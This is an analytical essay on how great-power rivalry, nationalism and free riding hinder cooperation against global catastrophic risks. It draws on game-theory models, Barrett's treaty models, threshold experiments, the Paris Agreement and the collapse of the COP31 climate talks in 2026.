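# Nationalism, great-power rivalry and collective action failure as obstacles to reducing global catastrophic risks

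## The argument and the three causes it combines

A global catastrophic risk is an event or process that could severely harm humanity worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and the misuse of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these are also existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. No country can remove global catastrophic risks alone. A familiar argument in international politics holds that countries often fail to remove them together because political authority stops at the borders these threats cross, and states that compete with one another will not protect what they share.

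The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a current version of the argument in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the annual statement accompanying its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board wrote that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become "increasingly aggressive, adversarial, and nationalistic", and that winner-takes-all competition among them was undermining the cooperation needed to reduce the risks from nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and AI.

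The argument combines three distinct causes. Great-power rivalry is competition for security, influence and technology among the strongest states, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Nationalism is the view that one's nation has a special claim on loyalty and should govern itself. Nationalists often also believe that their nation's interests come before those of outsiders. A collective action failure occurs when members of a group, each acting in its own interest, produce an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. The three often occur at once, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

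### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

Protection against a worldwide threat is usually a global public good, which is a benefit, such as a stable climate, that reaches every country whether or not that country helped provide it. Anyone who enjoys such a benefit but leaves others to provide it is free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses air pollution as its example. Each person is tempted to let everyone else keep the air clean, so countries pass laws that force people to pollute less.

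No authority above states can impose laws on them or enforce their agreements. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama told Nathan Gardels in *The Stubborn Nation-State* that even if someone designed a body to stand over nation states, it could not enforce its will while they held the means of coercion. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining.

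The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why that is hard. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain a dangerous activity, such as burning coal or building a weapon. A state that restrains itself loses 1 point on net and gives the other state 2. The table lists State A's payoff first, then State B's.

| | State B restrains itself | State B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
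| **State A does not** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 2 by doing the same and 3 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by carrying on. So A does better by carrying on whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore carry on and get 1 each, though joint restraint would have given them 2 each. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that only the order of the payoffs matters: the temptation to exploit the other (3) is highest, followed by the reward for joint restraint (2), the punishment for joint failure (1) and the sucker's payoff (0).

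Each state needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. It need not distrust the other or guess what the other will do. Even a state certain of its partner's good faith would still gain by carrying on, so trust alone cannot solve a dilemma of this kind when the parties interact only once.

Cooperation can be easier to sustain when the same players meet repeatedly. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the results, described a strategy in which a player cooperates until the other side defects, then never cooperates again. This can sustain cooperation when nobody knows which round will be the last. With the payoffs above, a state facing that strategy gets 2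 points in every round if it keeps cooperating, or 3 points once and 1 point in each later round if it defects. Cooperating earns at least as many points on average whenever the chance of another round is one half or more. Cooperation also depends on each side noticing a breach, which is why verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, matters so much in arms control.

Anarchy therefore leaves room for cooperation, and theorists disagree about how much. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism, thought that anarchy pushes states of every ideology into self-help, or looking after themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* discusses several of his critics, including Robert Keohane and Alexander Wendt. Keohane used game theory to argue that institutions can widen what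 self-interested states see as their interest. Wendt held that self-help is a practice states have developed through dealing with each other, and that it does not follow from anarchy alone.

### Free riding, rivalry and national loyalty

Two close allies could face the payoffs in the table, because free riding requires only a shared benefit and a private cost, not hostility. Bruce Jones (2021) pointed out in *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States and Europe, which ought to agree on climate, had been out of step for years after Washington withdrew from the Paris Agreement. Alliances also failed to predict agreement in the 2008 financial crisis. China, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia largely went along with the American proposals for stimulus, while Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed their main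 thrust. Those three governments may have thought the policy mistaken, so the episode does not prove free riding, but it does show that alliances are a poor guide to who will pay for what.

Rivalry adds a different obstacle. Waltz argued that anarchy limits cooperation because a state cannot be sure of another's intentions and fears that the other will gain more from a deal. In the security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Concern about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival, can then prevent an agreement that would leave both better off. A pure free rider would accept a bargain worth 2 to itself and 5 to its neighbour, but a state that expected to fight that neighbour might refuse it.

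None of this requires nationalism in the modern sense. Rivalry has looked much the same even as its motives have changed. Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta, which began in 431 BCE, to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. People in both cities were loyal to them, but his explanation does not depend on that loyalty. The Cold War rivals divided over communism. According to Robert Litwak of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, nationalism and expansive claims of sovereignty drive today's competition.

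National loyalty is the hardest of the three causes to isolate because the table already includes a mild form of it, with each state counting only its own points. If the points can be added across countries, a government that gave foreigners the same weight as its citizens would always restrain itself, since restraint takes 1 point from its own side and gives the other side 2. Ordinary preference for compatriots therefore helps make free riding tempting.

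The stronger claim is that loyalty can block cooperation even where national interests agree. Jones offered the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 as an example. The disease had emerged in China, and the Chinese government distrusted international help and fought references to the disease's Chinese origins, although every country had an interest in stopping the spread. A government may also have material reasons to play down an outbreak, so pride is only part of the explanation. Resistance can also come from the public and the press. When John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, reached a joint statement with China in April 2021 and spoke of needing it as a partner, critics at home accused him of kowtowing. Some of them objected to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, which is a moral complaint rather than a nationalist one. Still, the two governments had agreed on climate before domestic opinion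 made that agreement politically harder to sustain.

### From the hydrogen bomb to risk factors

All three causes appear in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the appeal that gave rise to the Pugwash conferences of scientists. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They concluded that governments must renounce war, which would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". But they thought the greatest obstacle to understanding was that the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract", and people could hardly imagine that they and their own grandchildren were in danger.

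The Russell-Einstein Manifesto questioned whether a ban on nuclear weapons would be enough. Once war broke out, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs, because a side that made them alone would win. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which victory is the temptation to defect. The manifesto still welcomed a ban as a first step, since any agreement between East and West would help to lower tension, and a ban that both sides believed in would lessen the fear of surprise attack. It thus treated agreements as a way to improve relations, whereas later writers have often wanted better relations to come first. Two signatories had reservations about the terms. Hermann Muller wanted it understood that any general reduction in arms would be balanced, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie that limits on sovereignty would be agreed by all and serve the interests of all.

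Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, later made the argument quantitative. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he distinguished an existential risk, such as an asteroid, from an existential risk factor, which raises other risks whether or not it could destroy humanity directly. He measured a risk factor by how much total existential risk over the coming century would fall without it. Ord put the total at about one in six and guessed that removing any chance of great-power war would cut it by something like a tenth, or between one and two percentage points, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He estimated that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

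These are one philosopher's rough guesses, and Ord presented them as such. Risk factors also overlap, so the reductions cannot simply be added up. The figures can also change. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war, while the risk from climate change was falling. On Ord's 2020 figures, peace among the great powers is important but not decisive. Guaranteeing it would reduce existential risk far more than stopping every asteroid, but nine-tenths of the risk would remain.

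Adam Thomson, a former diplomat who directs the European Leadership Network, went further. In a speech to a conference on effective altruism, Thomson (2023) called great-power competition the single greatest driver of existential risk from human causes, arguing that the great powers create the dangerous technologies, are the most likely to use them, and can block efforts to control them. Ord's estimate of a tenth does not establish this, but it covers only the threat of war. Thomson's claim also includes competition without fighting, such as a race to build a new technology, and nobody has a good estimate of the risk from great-power competition as a whole.

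### Three versions of the precondition claim

The precondition claim is that great-power rivalry must be reduced before global catastrophic risks can be addressed. This is a natural conclusion to draw if rivalry raises so many risks. People mean at least three different things by it, and evidence that would refute one would not refute the others.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
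|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Without lower rivalry, the great powers cannot cooperate enough to reduce the risk. | A clear case in which intense rivals did so. |
| More likely | Lower rivalry makes cooperation more frequent or deeper. | A record in which cooperation is no more common when rivalry is low, after allowing for the cost and difficulty of the problem. |
| Sufficient | Once rivalry falls, cooperation follows. | Cases in which states on good terms, facing a shared threat, still failed to act. |

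*Great Powers Have Lost the Plot* (2024), a memo from the Stimson Center, another Washington institute, comes closest to the strict form of the necessary version. It argues that the world can continue "unbridled major power confrontation" or cooperate against existential threats, "but not both". The memo supports this with an imagined history written from 2050, in which rivalry has led to a depression, a badly handled pandemic and flooded cities. This scenario describes a possible future but does not test whether cooperation under rivalry is impossible.

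Litwak made a more careful version of the argument in *Geostrategic Competition and Climate Change*, written for the Wilson Center. The paper calls avoiding "unconstrained" competition a prerequisite for managing the climate threat, by which Litwak meant limiting the rivalry, not ending it. Litwak argued that unconstrained competition prevents powers from keeping climate separate from their quarrels, even when they share an interest in a stable climate. In a 2021 exchange that Litwak cited, Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told Kerry that climate cooperation "cannot possibly be divorced" from wider tensions, while Kerry insisted that climate was a global matter and not a geostrategic weapon. Making cooperation on one matter depend on conduct in another is called issue linkage, and one party can impose it alone. Litwak proposed talks on flashpoints such as Taiwan, continued limits on nuclear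 arms, and a set of basic principles among the three powers. Litwak wrote that even these measures would give climate diplomacy an opening but not assure its success, so the paper treats limits on rivalry as necessary but not sufficient.

The Council on Foreign Relations describes its series that included Jones's paper as exploring how stable relations among the major powers can supply the "essential foundation" for cooperation. Jones instead asked how to negotiate while distrust lasts. Intense rivalry does not rule cooperation out, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on polio and smallpox during the Cold War. But the Cuban Missile Crisis came between the two campaigns, so the joint work did not calm the rivalry as the signatories of 1955 might have hoped.

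Jones compared three approaches. Governments could keep global problems in separate compartments and negotiate as if the rivalry did not exist, but domestic politics or worsening relations can easily overwhelm such efforts. Western countries could jointly put pressure on China, but this requires a reliable United States, and Washington had repeatedly abandoned agreements. Jones preferred a third approach, borrowed from arms control, which assumes that countries will cheat and builds in independent checks. On climate, for example, the United States, China, Japan and Europe all have reasons to avoid costly cuts, and each would use another's cheating as an excuse. Credible reporting would weaken that excuse. Jones conceded that cooperation becomes significantly harder when competition turns into outright enmity. The paper therefore accepts that lower rivalry makes cooperation more likely, but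 rejects the claim that cooperation depends on it.

Thomson stressed great-power competition as a driver of risk, but also expected it never to disappear and wanted to keep it from interfering with efforts to reduce existential risks. In Nathan Sears's theory, success depends on the great powers reaching a consensus about the threat, but the theory likewise leaves open whether they must first become friendlier.

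Litwak and Jones use different terms, but both would let the competition continue under rules. They disagree about what has to come first. The polio work is an awkward case for Litwak because it began in 1956, before the Cuban crisis had frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a direct line between their leaders, and before the main treaties limiting nuclear arms. If that counts as unconstrained competition, cooperation was possible under it. Litwak could fairly reply that sharing a vaccine required far less of either side than giving up coal and oil would, but this shifts part of the explanation from the rivalry to the difficulty of the task. If "unconstrained" comes to mean only that the rivals have stopped cooperating, no case could count against the claim, so the degree of rivalry has to be judged by something else, such as military crises, arms spending or whether the two sides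 are still talking.

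## Free riding: why states underpay for shared protection

The classic account of free riding is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to advance it, contrary to what many scholars had assumed. A member of a large group who helps to pay for a shared benefit bears the full cost of contributing but receives only a small part of the resulting benefit. A self-interested member will therefore contribute nothing, even if every member wants the benefit. Olson thought that large groups could overcome this by individually rewarding members who contribute or penalizing those who don't, but no authority above states can impose such rewards or penalties on them.

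### Why the largest members pay most

Olson expected small groups to do better, because each member receives more of the benefit and one of them may want it enough to pay alone. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett wrote that an all-or-nothing project will probably go ahead if at least one country would gain more from it than the whole project costs.

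Suppose a warning system costs 10 to build and is worth 12 to one large country and 3 to each of four small ones. No small country would build it alone, but the large one would, because it gains 2 by doing so. It then pays the entire cost and receives half of the total benefit of 24. Each small country gains 3 without paying, which is more than the large country gains.

The same thing happens when countries can choose how much protection to buy. The large country buys protection until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. By then the small countries already have more protection than they would have bought for themselves, so they add little or nothing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. The group still ends up with too little protection, because the large country ignores what its spending is worth to the others.

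UN peacekeeping roughly fits this pattern. The permanent members of the Security Council pay most of the cost, but they also decide which operations to support, so they are partly paying for control. Barrett thought that polio vaccines met the condition for one country to act alone, because they were worth more to the United States than they cost to develop. However, a private American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research, so the example shows that the United States benefited greatly but not that its government was willing to pay.

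Olson's argument gives a reason to expect some protection even among rivals. A great power with enough at stake will pay for protection for its own sake, and its rivals will benefit whether or not it wants them to. But for many threats the cost exceeds what any one country would gain, so several must agree to share it.

### How large a treaty can be without an enforcer

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries a self-enforcing, or stable, environmental agreement could include. In the model, treaty members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

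Suppose ten identical countries can each cut their emissions or leave them alone. A cut costs the country that makes it 4.5 and gives all ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 1 each. A country that cuts alone loses 3.5, so without a treaty nobody cuts and everyone gets 0. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 4.5, for a net gain of 5.5. But if one country doesn't cut while the other nine do, it receives 9 and pays nothing.

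Suppose some of the countries form a coalition. Each member's cut still costs 4.5, and it brings the coalition a benefit of 1 per member. A coalition of four would gain only 4 from each cut, so its members would not make any, but with a fifth member the gain would rise to 5 and they would all cut.

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | A member that leaves would net | Total for all ten |
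|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 5 | 33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 9 | 55 |

A coalition of five is stable. If one member left, the other four would stop cutting, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. No outsider wants to join either, since its payoff would fall from 5 to 1.5. A coalition of six is unstable because a member gets 1.5 by staying and 5 by leaving. The other five would keep cutting without it because each would still gain 0.5. They could threaten to stop, but the sixth member need not believe them, since stopping would hurt them too. Every larger coalition is also unstable, because a member that leaves saves 4.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own cut.

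Five is therefore the only size at which a coalition both cuts emissions and holds together. Groups of three or fewer are stable only trivially, because they cut nothing and one more member would not change that. The total of 27.5 is half of what full cooperation would bring, and the five countries that cut emissions receive less than a tenth of that total.

The others would gain as a group by paying a sixth country to join, since its cut would be worth 9 to them in total and it would need only 3.5 in compensation. But each would prefer the others to pay, so countries would free ride on the payments instead of on the emissions cuts. Barrett therefore argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that compensation alone has almost no effect on how much cooperation countries can sustain when only credible threats hold an agreement together.

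Changing the cost of a cut in the same example gives a less obvious result.

| Cost of a cut | Stable coalition | Total with that coalition | Total if all ten cut | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 | 50% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | 90% |

The treaty attracts the most members when full cooperation would achieve the least. If cuts cost little, two countries will make them on their own, and the other eight can stay out knowing those cuts will still happen. Adding countries makes the problem worse. With a hundred countries and a cost of 4.5, the stable coalition still has five members and achieves only 5 per cent of what full cooperation would. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a treaty is changing what countries do.

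Countries can usually choose how deeply to cut, and Barrett's own model allows for this. A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, uses an early version in which each further cut costs more than the last. With ten countries, the stable treaty has three members. It raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Members reward a country for joining by cutting more themselves, and punish it for leaving by cutting less. When many countries share a resource, the loss of one member changes the others' best choice only slightly, so the punishment is too mild to stop that member from leaving.

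Two countries can make far stronger threats against each other than a large group can. If Canada and the United States agree to clean up the Great Lakes, and each would gain by polluting if the other did, then each knows that a breach will end the agreement. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries went ahead without it. That may have been good for the climate, but it meant the United States lost little by staying out.

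The result depends on the formulas assumed for costs and benefits. In the FAO chapter, other plausible formulas produce stable treaties of any size, from no members to every country, although large treaties among many countries still appear only where they add little. The model also does not explain which countries join, since all would rather stay outside. Differences between countries would help explain this, because those with the most to gain could join first, much as Olson's largest member contributes first.

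A more basic objection is that governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Barrett's 1994 article therefore includes a second model, in which countries interact indefinitely. In that model, a threat to end cooperation for good is weak, because after a breach all the countries would do better to forgive it and resume cooperating. A country that foresaw this would not fear the threat. Barrett allowed only threats that the countries would not all prefer to drop after a breach, and again found that treaties could do little to improve matters. Penalties that do not harm those who impose them can help, such as the trade restrictions on outsiders in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer or in proposed climate clubs.

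### Threats that need one country and threats that need all

Emission cuts are only one kind of protection. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods into five types by what countries must do to supply them. The table pairs each type with a risk.

| Type | How countries supply the protection | Example of a risk | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One country, or a few, can supply it for everyone. | An asteroid strike | One capable country |
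| Weakest link | The country that does least determines the result. | A deadly disease that survives in one country | Every country |
| Total effort | The sum of all countries' efforts determines the result. | Climate change | At least the large emitters |
| Mutual restraint | States agree on what not to do. | Nuclear war | Every state able to do the harm |
| Coordination | States follow a common rule that each prefers to follow if others do. | A slow response to a pandemic because countries report cases in incompatible ways | Enough states to make the rule useful |

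The earlier example of ten countries shows how much the type matters. Suppose an asteroid would cost each country 10, and a single mission costing 4.5 would divert it. A country that launched the mission alone would still net 5.5, so any of them would rather launch it than let the asteroid hit. The other nine would free ride and gain 10 each. The combined net gain of 95.5 would still be the maximum, because a second mission would add nothing. Emission cuts also cost each country 4.5, but a country that cuts alone ends up worse off. Five countries must cut together before those making the cuts gain anything, and even then the combined net gain is only half of what is possible.

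Each country capable of asteroid defence might wait for another to pay. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why cooperate?*, noted that such goods can go undersupplied for this reason. Other countries might also object to deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives. According to the Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense*, any programme to do so would severely challenge long-standing legal restrictions that help keep nuclear rivalry stable. A country that can afford the mission might therefore need other countries' consent more than their money.

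Weakest-link problems can be solved only if every country does its part, but countries do not always have a reason to free ride. If every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one may gain a great deal by eliminating it too, because it can then stop vaccinating. Barrett judged that this was true of smallpox eradication. A country may still fail because it lacks money or competent health services, but richer countries then have a selfish reason to help it.

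Defence against bioterrorism is harder. A country that prevents the release of a dangerous virus gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit, and it remains exposed if another country is careless. Barrett expected governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. International rules do not necessarily solve this problem. China had no legal duty to report the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, because the International Health Regulations then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments have since revised the regulations.

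One threat can also combine several types. If a laboratory publishes a good method for making AI systems safe, developers everywhere can use it, as they could a vaccine recipe. But preventing anyone from building a dangerous system depends on the least careful developer. In Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, Ben Harack argued that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology may all create weakest-link risks, which would require every major player to participate actively. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) examined how far the idea of a public good helps with the problems of advanced AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

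The idea of free riding has limits because it assumes that all countries regard the outcome as a benefit. Anomaly criticised Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods when people disagree about whether such bans are desirable. The same objection applies to proposals to restrain a technology that some governments want. A state that refuses to join may be free riding on the restraint of others, or it may not regard that restraint as a benefit, and penalties designed for free riders will not settle that disagreement.

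### Experiments with a shared disaster

In the ten-country example, each cut brings the same benefit. A catastrophe may instead have a threshold beyond which the damage suddenly becomes much worse. This could change the incentives, because a country has a selfish reason to contribute if its own cut would prevent the threshold from being crossed.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested this with groups of six players who each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it did not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had left. About half of the groups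 facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, but nearly all of those facing lower risks failed.

Failure clearly left everyone worse off only when the risk was 90 per cent. A player who paid an equal share of the target, €20, would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep €4 on average at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups at the lowest risk therefore had no financial reason to reach the target. At 90 per cent, half of the groups failed even though they knew exactly how much they needed.

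Players in that game could see one another's contributions but could not make promises. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players announce a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding individual pledge before contributing. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

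Ten groups knew that they needed 150 chips, and eight of them avoided the loss. Another ten knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. The remaining twenty knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, and all of them suffered the loss. They bought fewer than 80 chips on average, although they had proposed higher targets than the groups that succeeded. Among players who knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while around four in five of those who did not know it bought fewer than they had pledged.

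The price of a chip explains much of this. With a known threshold of 150, an equal share is 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who expects the other nine to buy their share can avoid a €15 loss by doing the same, so paying is the selfish choice. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point once the group is within that range. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 that each chip pays every player. Uncertainty about the threshold thus turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a €1 chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer.

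In a later experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. The table shows the results, as reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), alongside the value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer, calculated as before.

| What players knew about the threshold | Value of an extra €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
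|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups began to succeed once an extra chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. Even then, fewer than half succeeded, so a favourable incentive did not guarantee cooperation.

Both of these experiments gave players a single chance to pay. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of better information arriving partway through. They put 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six, with ten groups in each condition, and had them contribute over ten rounds. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 reached it. Of the ten that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three contributed at least $120. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $84–156, four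 groups did, and when it narrowed the range to $108–132, seven did. With so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the more precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg saw a parallel in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments adopted a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and then pledged cuts that were virtually certain to miss it. When the threshold was uncertain, players in their experiment also proposed less than safety required, pledged less than their share of the proposal and paid less than they had pledged. The resemblance suggests that uncertainty may have weakened the governments' pledges too. But governments have other reasons to fall short, including the cost of cuts and lobbying by industries that would lose from them, and the history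 of climate talks cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty from these as an experiment can.

The students in the experiment could lose only €15, which they had just received, while a government risks lives and large parts of its economy. Those higher stakes might make a government more careful, but the people who pay for prevention may be dead before its benefits arrive. Ministers also spend other people's money and can lose office for spending it abroad. And a group of ten equal players is closer to a regional treaty than to negotiations among nearly 200 unequal countries. The two groups that failed in 2012 despite knowing the threshold each lost because a single player broke a pledge.

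Richer members of a group do not always contribute more, as Olson's argument would suggest they should. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing and so stayed richer. Once players could choose how much to pay, the rich still paid much less than the poor. Groups did far better when players could announce what they intended to pay, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference.

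Unlike the students, governments can also inspect one another, restrict trade and tie one negotiation to another, which could make cooperation easier than it was in the laboratory. But the students in the uncertain games knew the exact range in which the threshold lay and that every value in it was equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a widely discussed estimate that the concentration of carbon dioxide that would endanger the large polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million. This range is proportionally wider than either of the ranges at which groups began to succeed.

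The success rates are therefore poor forecasts of what governments will do. The effect of uncertainty is more likely to apply to governments, because it follows from the incentives and appeared in different countries with different rules. It also appeared among people who had no armies, no history of conflict and no reason to fear one another's gains. Talking helps such groups, and *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that it helped even when members came from different cultures, although it did not sway committed free riders. When nobody knows where a threat's danger point lies, much of the temptation to contribute too little would remain even if governments were on good terms.

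## Climate change: free riding or a conflict over who loses

Climate change is the standard example of free riding between states, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 does little to stop free riding. Its members aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government decides how much its country will cut emissions and submits a new pledge every five years. It must report its emissions and progress, but it faces no penalty for missing its target, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot impose one. Nearly every government joined, and each could do so without cutting emissions more than it would have anyway. Members can also leave easily. President Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

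The UN Environment Programme compares countries' pledges each year with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. Its October 2026 report projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would fall to 2.6°C if countries fulfilled their pledges, and to about 2.1°C if they also met their additional net-zero targets. The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as is still possible would take a cut of 45 per cent.

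The American reversal explains only part of this shortfall. According to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026), the UN report estimated that changes in US policy would add about 1.5 billion tonnes to annual emissions in 2035 and 0.1 to 0.2°C to projected warming. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

One would expect pledges this weak if each country were leaving the work to others, but also if coal, oil and gas producers were strong enough to block cuts at home whatever other countries did. The collapse of the 2026 climate summit helps to tell these explanations apart.

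### The collapse of COP31

Nearly 200 governments meet each year at the UN climate convention's Conference of the Parties (COP). They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. COP31 opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026, with Turkey presiding and Australia leading the negotiations. It ended two days late, on 22 November, without agreement on the "Antalya Pact", a non-binding political statement that both countries had made their main goal.

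According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), the final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while acknowledging that temperatures would exceed it within years. It called for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy consumers use by 2035, and for carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from burning fuel, to reach a scale of billions of tonnes. But it did not name coal, oil or gas, although governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels.

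Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected this text in the final hours. Speaking for the EU, the Irish climate minister Darragh O'Brien objected that the text left out the main cause of climate change and went back on earlier commitments. Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize also opposed it.

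Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) reports that at least 32 countries refused, while European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) puts the number at more than 130. The larger number probably comes from a letter demanding that any deal mention the transition away from fossil fuels. About 130 countries backed the letter, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Oil States Hijacked COP31*. A country could support that demand and still accept a pact without it, so the lower figure is a better guide to how many refused.

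Saudi Arabia led the opposition to naming fossil fuels. Delegates told Reuters that in the second week it insisted that the text leave out fossil fuels and promote carbon capture. Oil provided 52 per cent of Saudi government revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the International Monetary Fund expected a regional war to help shrink the economy by 3.3 per cent that year, according to The Straits Times' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP31 failure*. Russia also ruled out any mention of fossil fuels. Its delegate warned that cutting supply faster than demand could cause energy shortages and price shocks, as Outlook India's *EU Rejects Antalya Pact As COP31 Becomes Longest-Ever UN Climate Summit* reported.

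Governments also disagreed about money. At COP30 in Brazil a year earlier, they had called for finance to help poorer countries adapt to a warmer climate to triple by 2035. The first draft of the Antalya Pact set the target at $120 billion, but the final version omitted the figure, according to *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks* (Dinakar, 2026). Before most delegates arrived, Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, had called discussions of new climate finance "dead in the water". Countries at the summit pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which aims to raise at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029, according to *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (Down To Earth, 2026). The European Commission denied that finance had caused the failure, and the EU pointed to the €32.3 billion of public climate finance it had provided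 in 2025, according to *EU didn't endorse outcomes of COP31, faces criticism regarding climate finance* (Report, 2026).

Governments still adopted 46 decisions at the summit, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They placed the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement, issued guidance on international carbon markets and agreed to phase in a mechanism to help workers and communities through the energy transition. Around 80 countries separately signed up to the 35 per cent electricity target. But Carbon Brief judged some of the outcomes fairly limited or procedural. Governments also failed to agree on continuing their work programme on emission cuts, to which Saudi Arabia and Russia had objected.

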